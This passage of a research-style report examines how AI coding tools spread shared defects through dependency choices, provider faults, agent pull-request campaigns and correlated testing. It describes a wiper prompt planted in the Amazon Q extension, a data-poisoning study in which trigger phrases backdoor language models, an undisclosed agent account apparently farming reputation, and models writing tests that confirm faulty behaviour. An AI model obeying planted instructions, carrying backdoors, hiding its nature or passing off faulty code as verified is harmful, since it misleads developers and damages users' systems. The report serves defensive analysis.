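The agents' choices were also harder to repair. Of the vulnerable versions they chose, 36.8% could be fixed only by moving to a new major version, compared with 12.9% of those people chose. Such a move may require changes to the rest of the program, and slower repairs would leave more systems exposed when an attack begins.

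The difference between 2.5% and 1.6% may not be entirely due to the agents. People and agents choose different work, and agents may be more likely to get projects that already depend on old software. The totals also don't show how often agents chose the same vulnerable version.

A guide from the Open Source Security Foundation advises developers to tell their AI assistants to prefer the latest stable release of a dependency, but *YUL* (2026) argues that an agent can still use an old one because nothing enforces the instruction. It proposes a system that blocks outdated versions. It also cites earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems, though this correlation may partly reflect other weaknesses in neglected systems.

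### A compromised package in 2026

The newest version of a real package can be the dangerous one if an attacker has taken over the package. In a 2026 attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program published infected versions of about 170 npm packages. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* traces the entry point to an automated build process for TanStack, a group of widely used tools for building websites. The program stole temporary credentials that let it publish under the maintainers' names, then used them to infect more packages, including one with 1.3 million downloads a week.

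The harmful code ran during installation, so a project could be affected even if it never used the package. An agent that installed an infected version just to run a project's tests would have run the harmful code even if no one accepted the agent's work.

This attack began with a weakness in a build process, not with AI tools' choice of packages. Those choices could have increased the number of victims if coding models led more projects to depend on the affected packages, but there is no evidence that they did. Showing this would require a list of affected projects and a record of who or what added the package to each one. Even then, some of the projects that an agent set up would have used the same package without it.

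A project's exposure also depends on how it specifies versions. Many projects accept a range, such as any release from 3.0.6 up to the next major version. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* found that in a later wave of the attack, which infected 317 packages, projects with such ranges could pick up an infected release automatically. A project fixed to an older version would not have.

An agent that tends to choose old versions can therefore protect a project from a newly infected release but leave it open to flaws that attackers have known about for years. A rule that always selects the latest version has the opposite effect, unless it also includes a waiting period for new releases.

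## How a change at the model provider alters many customers' code

When a model provider changes its model or the software around it, the code customers receive from then on can be different. Their existing files stay as they are, whereas a new package release gives new files to the projects that install it. If the provider's change makes a certain mistake more common, many customers may accept that mistake within the same few days.

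### From a request to the code

A developer's request passes through several layers before it becomes code. The coding tool adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, about how the model should work and answer. It also sets the model's reasoning effort and the tools it can use. An agent may then read the project's files, look up documentation and load shared instruction files, such as the skill files that spread an invented package name through forks. All this text goes to a particular version of the model on the provider's servers, where serving software picks the answer one piece at a time.

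The provider controls the model version and usually the serving software. If it also makes the coding tool, it controls the hidden instructions and default settings too. It can change any of these for a large number of customers in a day. A new model version can introduce new patterns into the code it generates. Invicti found that each model tends to repeat its own placeholder secrets, so customers who switched to a new version on the same day might all start receiving the same new one. Outsiders can have a similar effect. If someone added an insecure example to a popular library's documentation, any agent that looked it up could copy the example.

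Different products can depend on the same model. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot GPT-5.1-Codex* (2026) describes a fault at a model supplier that affected Copilot Chat and Copilot's plugins for several code editors. That fault only made the model less available, but a fault in the model's output could have reached the same products.

Changing the tool can affect results even when the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Alibaba's agent tool Qwen Code with one fixed model. Each release tried twice to fix each of 50 real bugs. The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time.

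Chance explains part of that range. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of the bugs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points in each release's score. The best and worst of 35 equally good releases would then typically differ by about 10 points. The measured difference was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but the true gap between the best and worst was probably smaller than 16 points.

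Users may not notice that they have a new release. Four of the five agent tools that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 10 and 18 releases a week, and most command-line agents either update themselves or prompt users to update.

### Three server faults in August 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

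One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the misrouting more common, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic started deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September.

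A small share of requests can involve a large share of customers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If ten developers at a firm each independently had a 30% chance of this, there would be a 97% chance that it happened to at least one of them. Some users got many poor answers because the system tended to keep sending their requests to the same server. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of requests.

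The other two bugs affected how the servers picked each piece of text. From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

At about the same time, new code for choosing a model's next piece of text exposed an older bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most likely choice. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it also affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic does not say what share of requests either text-selection bug affected.

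Users began complaining about the problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late that month. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Defects from such bugs would probably cluster by date more than by type. A stray character can appear anywhere in a program, so two customers would rarely get the same error. A syntax error also usually stops the program from running. The routing bug could have done more lasting harm if it made Claude's usual mistakes more frequent, but the postmortem does not report which mistakes increased.

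### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

A change to a tool's instructions or default settings seems more likely to alter many customers' code in the same way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes another month of complaints to three such changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the tool appear frozen. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

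An effort setting can change an agent's behaviour considerably. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to extra high increased its number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4. The agent used some of the extra actions to inspect the project, though more actions don't necessarily produce better code.

The next change, on 26 March, contained a bug. To make it cheaper to resume a conversation after an hour's break, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning for the rest of the session, so the model might continue editing without a record of why it had made earlier edits. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

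On 16 April, Anthropic added a hidden instruction that limited the length of the model's messages, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing instructions one at a time. In one test, this instruction had lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew it on 20 April.

None of the three changes affected customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Two firms could therefore use the same model version on the same day and get different results because only one used Claude Code. Anthropic does not report what share of requests or users any of the changes affected.

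### Smaller faults in Codex

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account, lists several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. Codex also became less accurate when it repeatedly replaced a long conversation with a summary to free up space, so OpenAI changed the summarization method. A sampling bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and OpenAI expected to fix it within days.

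The investigation missed at least one fault. According to Fitch, the user who traced it, a Codex release of 1 October removed settings that tell programs where to find the shared libraries they need. Programs that Codex ran could then load a different library and run much more slowly. OpenAI had tested every version of the tool from 0.40 onwards, including the affected ones, but fixed the fault only on 9 January 2026, 100 days after the release and one day after Fitch reported it.

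### Fixing the model leaves the old code in place

These accounts describe poorer output and faulty tools, but no lasting defect in a customer's code. Neither company reports checking the code that customers accepted during the affected periods, so the lack of reported defects is weak evidence that there were none.

Tibo describes Codex sometimes deleting a file and writing it again after a failed edit, which could leave the file missing if something interrupted the agent. A missing file would have been easy to notice, and a developer could usually restore it from the repository. Many security flaws, such as a missing permission check, are harder to notice.

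Suppose a provider's fault lasts a month and raises the share of generated changes with a missing permission check from 1% to 3%. If each of the thousand firms accepts ten relevant changes that month, the fault adds about 200 flaws. Correcting the model prevents new ones, but the firms have to find and repair the 200 themselves. If they repair 5% of the remaining flaws each month, about 108 will remain after a year. An agent that uses a file containing one of these flaws as an example could copy the flaw into new code.

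If a provider announces the dates of a fault, its customers could limit their search to changes made in that short period. They would also need to know which of those changes came from the affected model and tool. A provenance record, which stores that information with each change, would narrow the search further.

### A compromised coding tool

An attacker who gains control of a coding tool can reach its customers without finding a flaw in each customer's code. In July 2025, an intruder used a credential with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for the code editor VS Code. Amazon's automated process then included it in version 1.84.0, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July and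 describes the added code as instructions meant to make the AI erase data.

The malicious code contained a syntax error and did not run. AWS withdrew the release and published a clean version, but the code remained on customers' machines until they updated. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension. This is the total since its launch, not the number of people who had version 1.84.0.

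The reported aim was to damage users' systems, not to make Amazon Q write insecure code. But someone with the same access could have changed the tool's hidden instructions to make it write insecure code, and customers might have accepted that code as their own work. The flaws would have stayed in their code even after the bad release was removed.

Developers who switched editors could still have been exposed to a fault in the assistant. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in a component shared by Amazon Q's plugins for four editors. The flaw could let a malicious project run commands on a developer's computer if the developer agreed to trust the project. The bulletin does not describe this vulnerability as a second compromise.

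### Poisoned training data

An attacker could also try to change a model before its release through data poisoning, which means publishing harmful text that the developer later collects for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much harmful text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish.

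With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise wrote normally. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would require far more documents for a large model.

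The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in smaller experiments that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. In the language experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would write insecure code. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, considers it unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for hidden flaws in code, which earlier research found harder to produce than gibberish. The training text probably has few clean examples of a rare trigger phrase to counteract the poisoned ones, but it has many ordinary login pages that would counteract a poisoned example of a login page. A flaw that appeared only after a rare phrase would also reach few customers. To affect many firms, an attacker would need a trigger that developers commonly use, such as the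 name of a popular library, or a flaw that needs no trigger.

### What version pinning can do

A customer can avoid sudden changes by pinning a version, which means using one exact release until someone decides to change it. But pinning a model does not pin the software that serves it. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's learned parameters without giving it a new version number. Even so, faulty serving software degraded some Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025, and pinning Opus 4.1 would not have protected a customer.

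Pinning the coding tool as well protects more layers from change. A firm that kept a Claude Code release from before March 2026 would probably have avoided that spring's changes. But a firm that had pinned a release with the discarded-reasoning bug would have kept the bug after Anthropic fixed it. A firm that had pinned version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension would likewise have kept the malicious code. Similarly, if a new model version stops writing a placeholder secret, customers who stay with the old version will continue to receive it.

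A waiting period helps only if somebody finds the fault in time. A firm that adopted each release two weeks late, and skipped any that others had found to be faulty, would have avoided the bad Amazon Q release, which AWS disclosed six days after publication. It would still have had the Codex fault for 86 of the 100 days, or for a full 100 days if it had also waited two weeks to adopt the fix. If every customer waited, there would be fewer people to discover faults.

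If the thousand firms pin different model versions, a fault in one release reaches only some of them, but if they all pin the same version, they share its faults for longer. Providers eventually retire old models, so firms still using one may all have to switch to a new version at about the same time.

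## Coding agents that open pull requests across many repositories

When a provider changes its model, only code that customers later request is affected, but someone who runs a coding agent can also have it propose changes to the repositories of organizations that requested nothing. Each project decides separately whether to merge, and its maintainers may not know that hundreds of other projects are reviewing much the same change.

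### From an issue to a merge

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot received an issue (a bug report or feature request), wrote the code for it and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented on the code, and Copilot changed it in a second commit and replied. The process ends with the project's automated tests and a maintainer's decision.

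Coding agents get their tasks in different ways. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign issues to Copilot, while Devin takes tasks through Slack or a web page and can select some itself. Developers start OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, for example from a code editor. Russo (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026) notes that these three open pull requests from the developer's account, whereas Copilot and Devin have their own accounts. A reviewer may therefore see only the developer's name on work done by Codex, Cursor or Claude Code.

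*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) covers 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 repositories and reports that one person usually both reviews the agent's work and modifies it.

### Mostly separate requests by separate people

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset Li and colleagues assembled. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents, from 72,189 developers in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. It includes full records of reviews and comments for 33,596 of them, in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

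These data describe an early period. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million agent pull requests in June 2026, about 18 times as many as AIDev contains. GitHub's September figure of about 110 million counts pull requests that an agent drafted, which is probably a broader group.

The AIDev dataset has about 1.6 repositories for every developer. We would expect a much higher ratio if mass campaigns produced most of the pull requests, so most were probably requested separately by people working on one or two projects. This is only an average, so a few operators could still have hundreds of repositories each.

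Russo's results also suggest that most agents work for people with a formal link to the project. In 317 repositories, owners or members launched 43.8% of agent pull requests, and collaborators or contributors launched 32.1%. Only 3.7% came from people with no such link. Devin opened nearly all the rest, and the records do not show who launched those. But Russo included only repositories with at least ten agent pull requests, so the sample would mostly miss a campaign that sent a single change to each of several hundred projects.

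### How many get merged, and how many come back out

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the AIDev subset with 4,027 pull requests by people in some of the same repositories. The merge rates below are calculated from Kraishan's counts and treat pull requests that were still open as unmerged. The last column gives the share of merged pull requests that Kraishan classified as reverted (undone) within 90 days.

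| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76.4% | 11.5% |

The five agents together have a merge rate of 71%, but without Codex it is 51%. Some of the difference between agents comes from the kind of work they do. Counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) imply that bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's, while new features made up 33% of Copilot's and 46% of Codex's. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that attributes of the submitter had more influence than anything else on whether a project merged a pull request, for both agents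 and people. A maintainer who merges their own Codex pull requests raises Codex's merge rate, whatever the quality of the code.

The revert rates are rough estimates because Kraishan looked for commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message suggesting a revert. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it may count the reversal of a different change to the same file. Only Codex's and Devin's revert rates differed significantly from people's. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes disagreement over how long agents' code lasts. One study found that human-written lines outlast those of every agent, while Kraishan found that people later changed some agents' code less often than human code.

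A revert rate, like a total count of security flaws, does not measure how often any one fault recurs. Codex's 6.1% revert rate amounts to about 1,080 pull requests, which may or may not have shared faults.

### How closely people look

Russo found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the AIDev subset were merged within six minutes of opening. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. In a comparison within the same repositories, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones.

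A developer may read the code in the agent's own window before opening a pull request, so a quick merge does not prove that nobody read it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, 79.1% of which showed no exchange of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. Of the 56 that showed human involvement, 54 came from Copilot or Devin. Only one of the 167 from Codex showed any, which may be because Codex users check the code before opening the pull request.

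Studies disagree about whether agents' work gets less scrutiny than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster and get more comments, but the differences are negligible. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests get slightly more discussion and have a longer median time to merge. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged agents' work several times faster and discussed it less.

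Agarwal and colleagues also found that the developer who launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if analysts count that developer as an independent reviewer, but less if they count the developer as the author. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to near the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026.

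The mix of repositories may explain some of the disagreement. Russo estimated that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stayed open came from differences between repositories, after allowing for the agent, the size and type of the change, and the project's popularity and activity. Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' work than in how they handled people's. If the same flawed change went to many projects, it would probably be accepted mostly by those that routinely merge agents' work with little review.

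### One instruction sent to hundreds of projects

Suppose an operator tells an agent to replace an outdated encryption call in 300 projects, and the replacement leaves out a check. The agent opens all 300 pull requests in an afternoon. The projects' tests pass because none of them covers the missing check. If each project's reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing the omission, about 90 projects reject or correct the change and 210 merge it.

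There is a 97% chance that at least one of the first ten reviewers would notice the problem. But that reviewer's comment would appear on one project's page, and the other 290 reviewers have no reason to look there. Only the operator is in a position to read all the replies and withdraw the remaining pull requests.

Suppose that 300 developers each ask their own agent for the same replacement during the same month. The flaw could reach the same 210 projects, though less suddenly than in a campaign. No operator could withdraw the change, and the flaw would be harder to trace because there would be no list of where the change went.

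Reviewers at least see the other agent changes in their own project. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 79.4% of agent pull requests in the AIDev subset were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. These overlapping pull requests came from only 40.2% of the repositories, so agents' work is concentrated in certain projects, where reviewers often have several agent changes waiting.

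### How similar the changes are

If different users' agents made the same edits across many repositories, their separate requests could have the effect of a coordinated campaign. The available measurements do not settle whether agents do this. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026, with the 2026 versions taken after agents had left traces in the projects. It measured how similar functions were to each other in wording, structure and purpose. Similarity fell in the Java projects and did not change significantly in the Python ones.

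This is some evidence against a general convergence, but Marchezan and colleagues measured similarity within each project. The code within each of two projects could become more varied even if both received the same new login code. In an older project, recent agent-written code may also be too small a share of the total to affect the result.

*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports an average redundancy score of 0.287 for code in agents' pull requests, compared with 0.153 for code in people's. However, code can be redundant without matching the code that other projects received. A more direct test would compare agents' pull requests for one common task, such as adding a login page, across repositories, and do the same for people's pull requests.

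### Update bots

Projects received near-identical pull requests long before coding agents existed. GitHub's update bot, Dependabot, opens a pull request when one of a project's dependencies has a new version. If thousands of projects use that package, they may all receive the same version number change within a short time.

Li and colleagues summarize earlier research on such bots, which follow fixed rules, do a narrow job and write their messages from templates. Projects tend to accept a smaller share of their pull requests and respond to them more slowly, and developers tire of the notifications. Common reasons for rejecting the changes include sheer volume, false alarms and fixes that break something.

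An update bot can spread a bad release quickly, but maintainers can look up the shared fault by package name and version number. An agent that performs the same update may also rewrite the code that calls the package. If it makes the same mistake in each rewrite, the projects share a second fault that can't be identified by a version number.

### Campaigns with a single owner

A company that changes hundreds of its own repositories can correct a shared flaw more easily than outsiders or scattered users can, because it knows which repositories it changed, can test them together, and can order a reversal. Reviewers in different teams can still miss the same flaw, but the company can tell all of them once it is found.

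*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes a small campaign of this kind by a maintainer of Perl packages. From 17 March, a bot using the maintainer's personal Claude account proposed changes to 20 repositories of packages on CPAN, the Perl package archive. The bot could not merge anything. In three weeks, the maintainer merged 575 pull requests and published 58 releases, which fixed memory leaks, security holes and old bugs.

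Volunteers who test CPAN packages on many systems recorded 103 failures for one release of IPC-Run. The maintainer attributes these to systems that the project's own tests did not cover, and the count was back to zero five days later. YAML-Syck had 52 failures in one version, had none two versions later, then had 86 from a different problem. A change to XML::Parser broke other people's software, and the maintainer had to revert it.

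The maintainer insists on having reviewed all 575 pull requests in 21 days, but a commenter on the post links to two changes as examples of what gets missed at that speed. Someone who reviewed for eight hours every day would have about 17 minutes for each pull request. That is enough time for a small fix, but perhaps not for working out who depends on the old behaviour. However, one person controlled all 20 repositories and heard about the problems directly, which helps to explain why the repairs took only days.

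### Agents that contribute to other people's projects

Early in 2026, an account called Kai Gritun opened pull requests in 95 repositories, according to a report on longform.social. The pull requests led to 23 commits across 22 of the projects. The targets included widely used programming tools such as Nx and a Cloudflare software kit. The account's profile did not identify it as an AI agent's. A developer named Lawson found out because the agent emailed him.

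The report warns of "reputation farming", or building up a record of accepted work so that people will trust the account later. It does not describe any of the accepted code as faulty or malicious. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent. Since a submitter's standing strongly influences whether a project merges a change, a record of small, useful fixes could make it easier to get a harmful change accepted.

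Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its security agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, including some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. This figure includes only successful fixes, so it does not give an acceptance rate.

In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that feeds programs unusual inputs to find crashes. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how this works for C and C++ projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw, CodeMender receives the crash details, looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. During the trial, a Google engineer also reads each patch before the maintainers receive it with the private vulnerability report. Projects can opt out, and Google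 says it sends nothing to those that restrict AI-written code. *From Finding to Fixing* does not report how many patches maintainers have accepted, rejected or reverted.

These patches differ because each fixes a particular crash in a particular program, but they could still share a weakness. If CodeMender tended to block the input that caused a crash but leave open another route to the same flaw, its patches would still pass the crash test in every project. There is no evidence that it does this, and the tests and the engineers' review make it less likely.

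OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run a campaign that involves more people. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes dozens of its engineers working alongside maintainers and using models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs and filed 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects. That is about three pull requests per project, so maintainers were more likely to know what the campaign was.

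### Why a merge in a library spreads further

When the maintainers of a library merge a change, it goes into the next release and reaches every project that installs that release, whereas a change that a firm merges into its own application affects only one system. Software that depended on XML::Parser broke this way, although its users had not merged anything themselves.

If each of a thousand firms merges its own agent-written change, with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, about ten firms will have one. If they instead all rely on one library, and its maintainers merge one such change, there is a 1% chance that all thousand firms receive the fault. In practice, the firms would install the release on different days, so an early failure could warn the others.

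Agents write a smaller share of the code in heavily used packages than in new projects, which limits how often an agent's change reaches many systems through one package. But people who run agent campaigns on outside projects tend to choose heavily used packages. A security team can protect the most people by repairing a popular library, and someone building a reputation gains most from contributing to one. A few dozen merges into such packages could therefore add more to the risk of simultaneous failure than many thousands of merges in separate applications.

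### Overloaded reviewers

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, complain that agents make it easy to send contributions that still take a lot of work to check. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of AI-written security reports that lack specific details. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for dismissing pull requests as AI "slop", including failed builds, contributors who never answered questions, duplicates of pull requests that were still open, and people just trying out an AI tool on a stranger's project.

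Measurements of the added workload come mainly from companies that sell tools for managing it. Treude and Baltes cite Faros AI, which compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, across 22,000 developers in all. In the periods of highest use, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. Treude and Baltes point out that some of the increase in unreviewed merges may be an artefact, because reviews held in a conversation with an agent leave no trace on the pull request.

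Many projects have responded by rejecting or limiting pull requests. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of open-source AI policies, found that closing the offending pull requests was the most common countermeasure, at 48.4%. One project allows each contributor only three pull requests at a time. Treude and Baltes describe two projects with stricter rules. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for, and the web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. Such rules can stop a campaign by outsiders, but they don't address flaws in the code that maintainers' own agents write. Judging by Russo's figures, insiders seem to launch most agent pull requests.

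The operators reply that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them, and that a finished patch gets them fixed sooner than a report alone. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save, and present CodeMender's checks as the answer. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes funding to help maintainers turn AI findings into fixes that people install. The Perl maintainer estimates that three weeks with the bot produced most of a year's work.

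Both sides can be right, because a tested patch for a confirmed crash takes much less effort to judge than an unsolicited feature from a stranger. But someone who understands the project still has to read even a good patch. Google describes its engineers' review of CodeMender's patches as a temporary measure. If that review ends, a project's maintainer may be the first person to read a patch.

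## Why separate approvals can miss the same defect

Projects merge most of the pull requests that agents open, usually after automated tests and sometimes after a review. When many organizations each check their own generated changes in similar ways, a defect that passes one organization's checks will probably pass the others' too. One defect is unlikely to get past all of them only if their checks differ.

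### What ten passes are worth

Suppose ten organizations get code from the same coding model, and there is a 10% chance that the code has the same defect at all ten. Each organization runs a test that misses the defect half the time and always passes sound code, and all ten tests pass.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that the defect is there anyway. If D means that the code has the defect, and m is the probability that all ten tests miss it, then

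P(D | ten passes) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9).

If the tests miss the defect independently, the chance that all ten miss it, m, is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Passing all ten then lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to about 0.01%. If all ten organizations run essentially the same test, the effective sample size is one, because the tests all miss the defect or all catch it. Then m is 0.5, and passing all ten lowers the chance of a defect only to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

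Only someone who sees all ten results can rely on the 0.01% figure. An organization that knows only about its own pass faces a 5.3% chance of a defect, whether the ten organizations use independent tests or the same one. But if the defect is present, independent tests catch it at about five of the ten organizations, and all ten miss it only once in 1,024 times. With the same test everywhere, all ten miss it half the time.

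Real tests are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that one defect in ten depends on a condition that nobody's tests create, and that each test independently misses 44% of the other defects, so the overall miss rate is still 50%. Ten passes leave a 1.1% chance of a defect, about a hundred times as high as with fully independent tests. Another hundred passes would barely lower it, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from defects that none of the tests can catch.

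### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an organization can run a change before releasing it. Each run tests the change only on the inputs, data, load and time span in that run. A shop's checkout page may handle every test order but fail on an address with no postcode. A database search that takes milliseconds on a hundred test records may take minutes on a hundred million. Two customers buying the last item at the same moment may expose a fault that never appears when tests run one at a time. A ten-minute test won't show what happens when a security certificate expires in a year.

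Different organizations' sandboxes are likely to leave out the same things, for the same reasons. Real customer data is private, realistic load is expensive to simulate, and year-long tests are impractical. If a defect appears only under one of these missing conditions, every organization's tests will miss it.

Tests also miss many faults that need no unusual conditions to appear. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reports an experiment on code from 145 merged pull requests in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three Python projects. The researchers made small changes to the code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. Of the altered versions they could test, 17% in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas passed the project's own tests, even though a language model wrote a test that exposed the fault. The rates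 for pull requests in general are probably lower, because the researchers chose ones that the existing tests did not fully cover.

### Tests that confirm the fault

More tests help only if their expected results are correct. When a coding model writes tests for existing code, it may take the expected result from what the code does instead of what it should do. If the code is wrong, the test then requires the wrong result. As an early sign of this problem, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a model was worse at recognizing a correct expected result when the accompanying code had a bug.

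Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often an AI model writes tests that match a fault in the code it is shown. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 code altered to contain a fault, without the correct version, and asked it for tests. They then ran each test on both versions. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and exposed the fault. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

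In one SciPy example, the researchers reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function caused an error. The model then wrote a test that passed only if the error occurred.

Test-generation tools usually discard any test that fails on the current code, including tests that would expose a fault. Of the tests such a tool would have kept, between 11% (Qiskit) and 29% (pandas) required the faulty behaviour.

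These tests can also hinder later repairs. Between 83% and 91% of them still passed only if the fault was present at the end of the project history the researchers studied. Correcting the code would make such a test fail, and a developer or agent might conclude that the correction was wrong. The projects' own tests caught 36% of these faults at some later pull request in SciPy, but less than 8% in Qiskit and pandas.

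The faults were artificial and the tests came from one small model, so the percentages may not apply to the mistakes coding models make. The experiment also didn't check whether different users would get tests that confirmed the same fault. They seem likely to if the faulty code behaves the same way for all of them, since the tests' expected results come from that behaviour.

### When an agent's own tests pass

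Agents often write a change and its tests in one session. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) examined how well passing those tests indicates that the change is correct. They gave ten coding models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 sequences of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each model worked as an agent and submitted its code when it considered a request complete. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers then checked the code.

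The code failed the hidden tests for its request in 8.6% of all submissions, and in 8.3% of those that followed a passing run of the agent's own tests. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for the remaining submissions, so code was only slightly less likely to fail after a pass. The agents' testing could still have been useful, because they could fix any faults it exposed before they submitted. But after those repairs, a passing run is very weak evidence that the code is right.

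The agents also tended to fail in the same places. When two agents both failed in a sequence, their first failures were at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4% if the positions had been independent. In 44 of the 280 sequences, every agent failed on its first attempt, whereas fewer than one such sequence would be expected if the agents failed independently.

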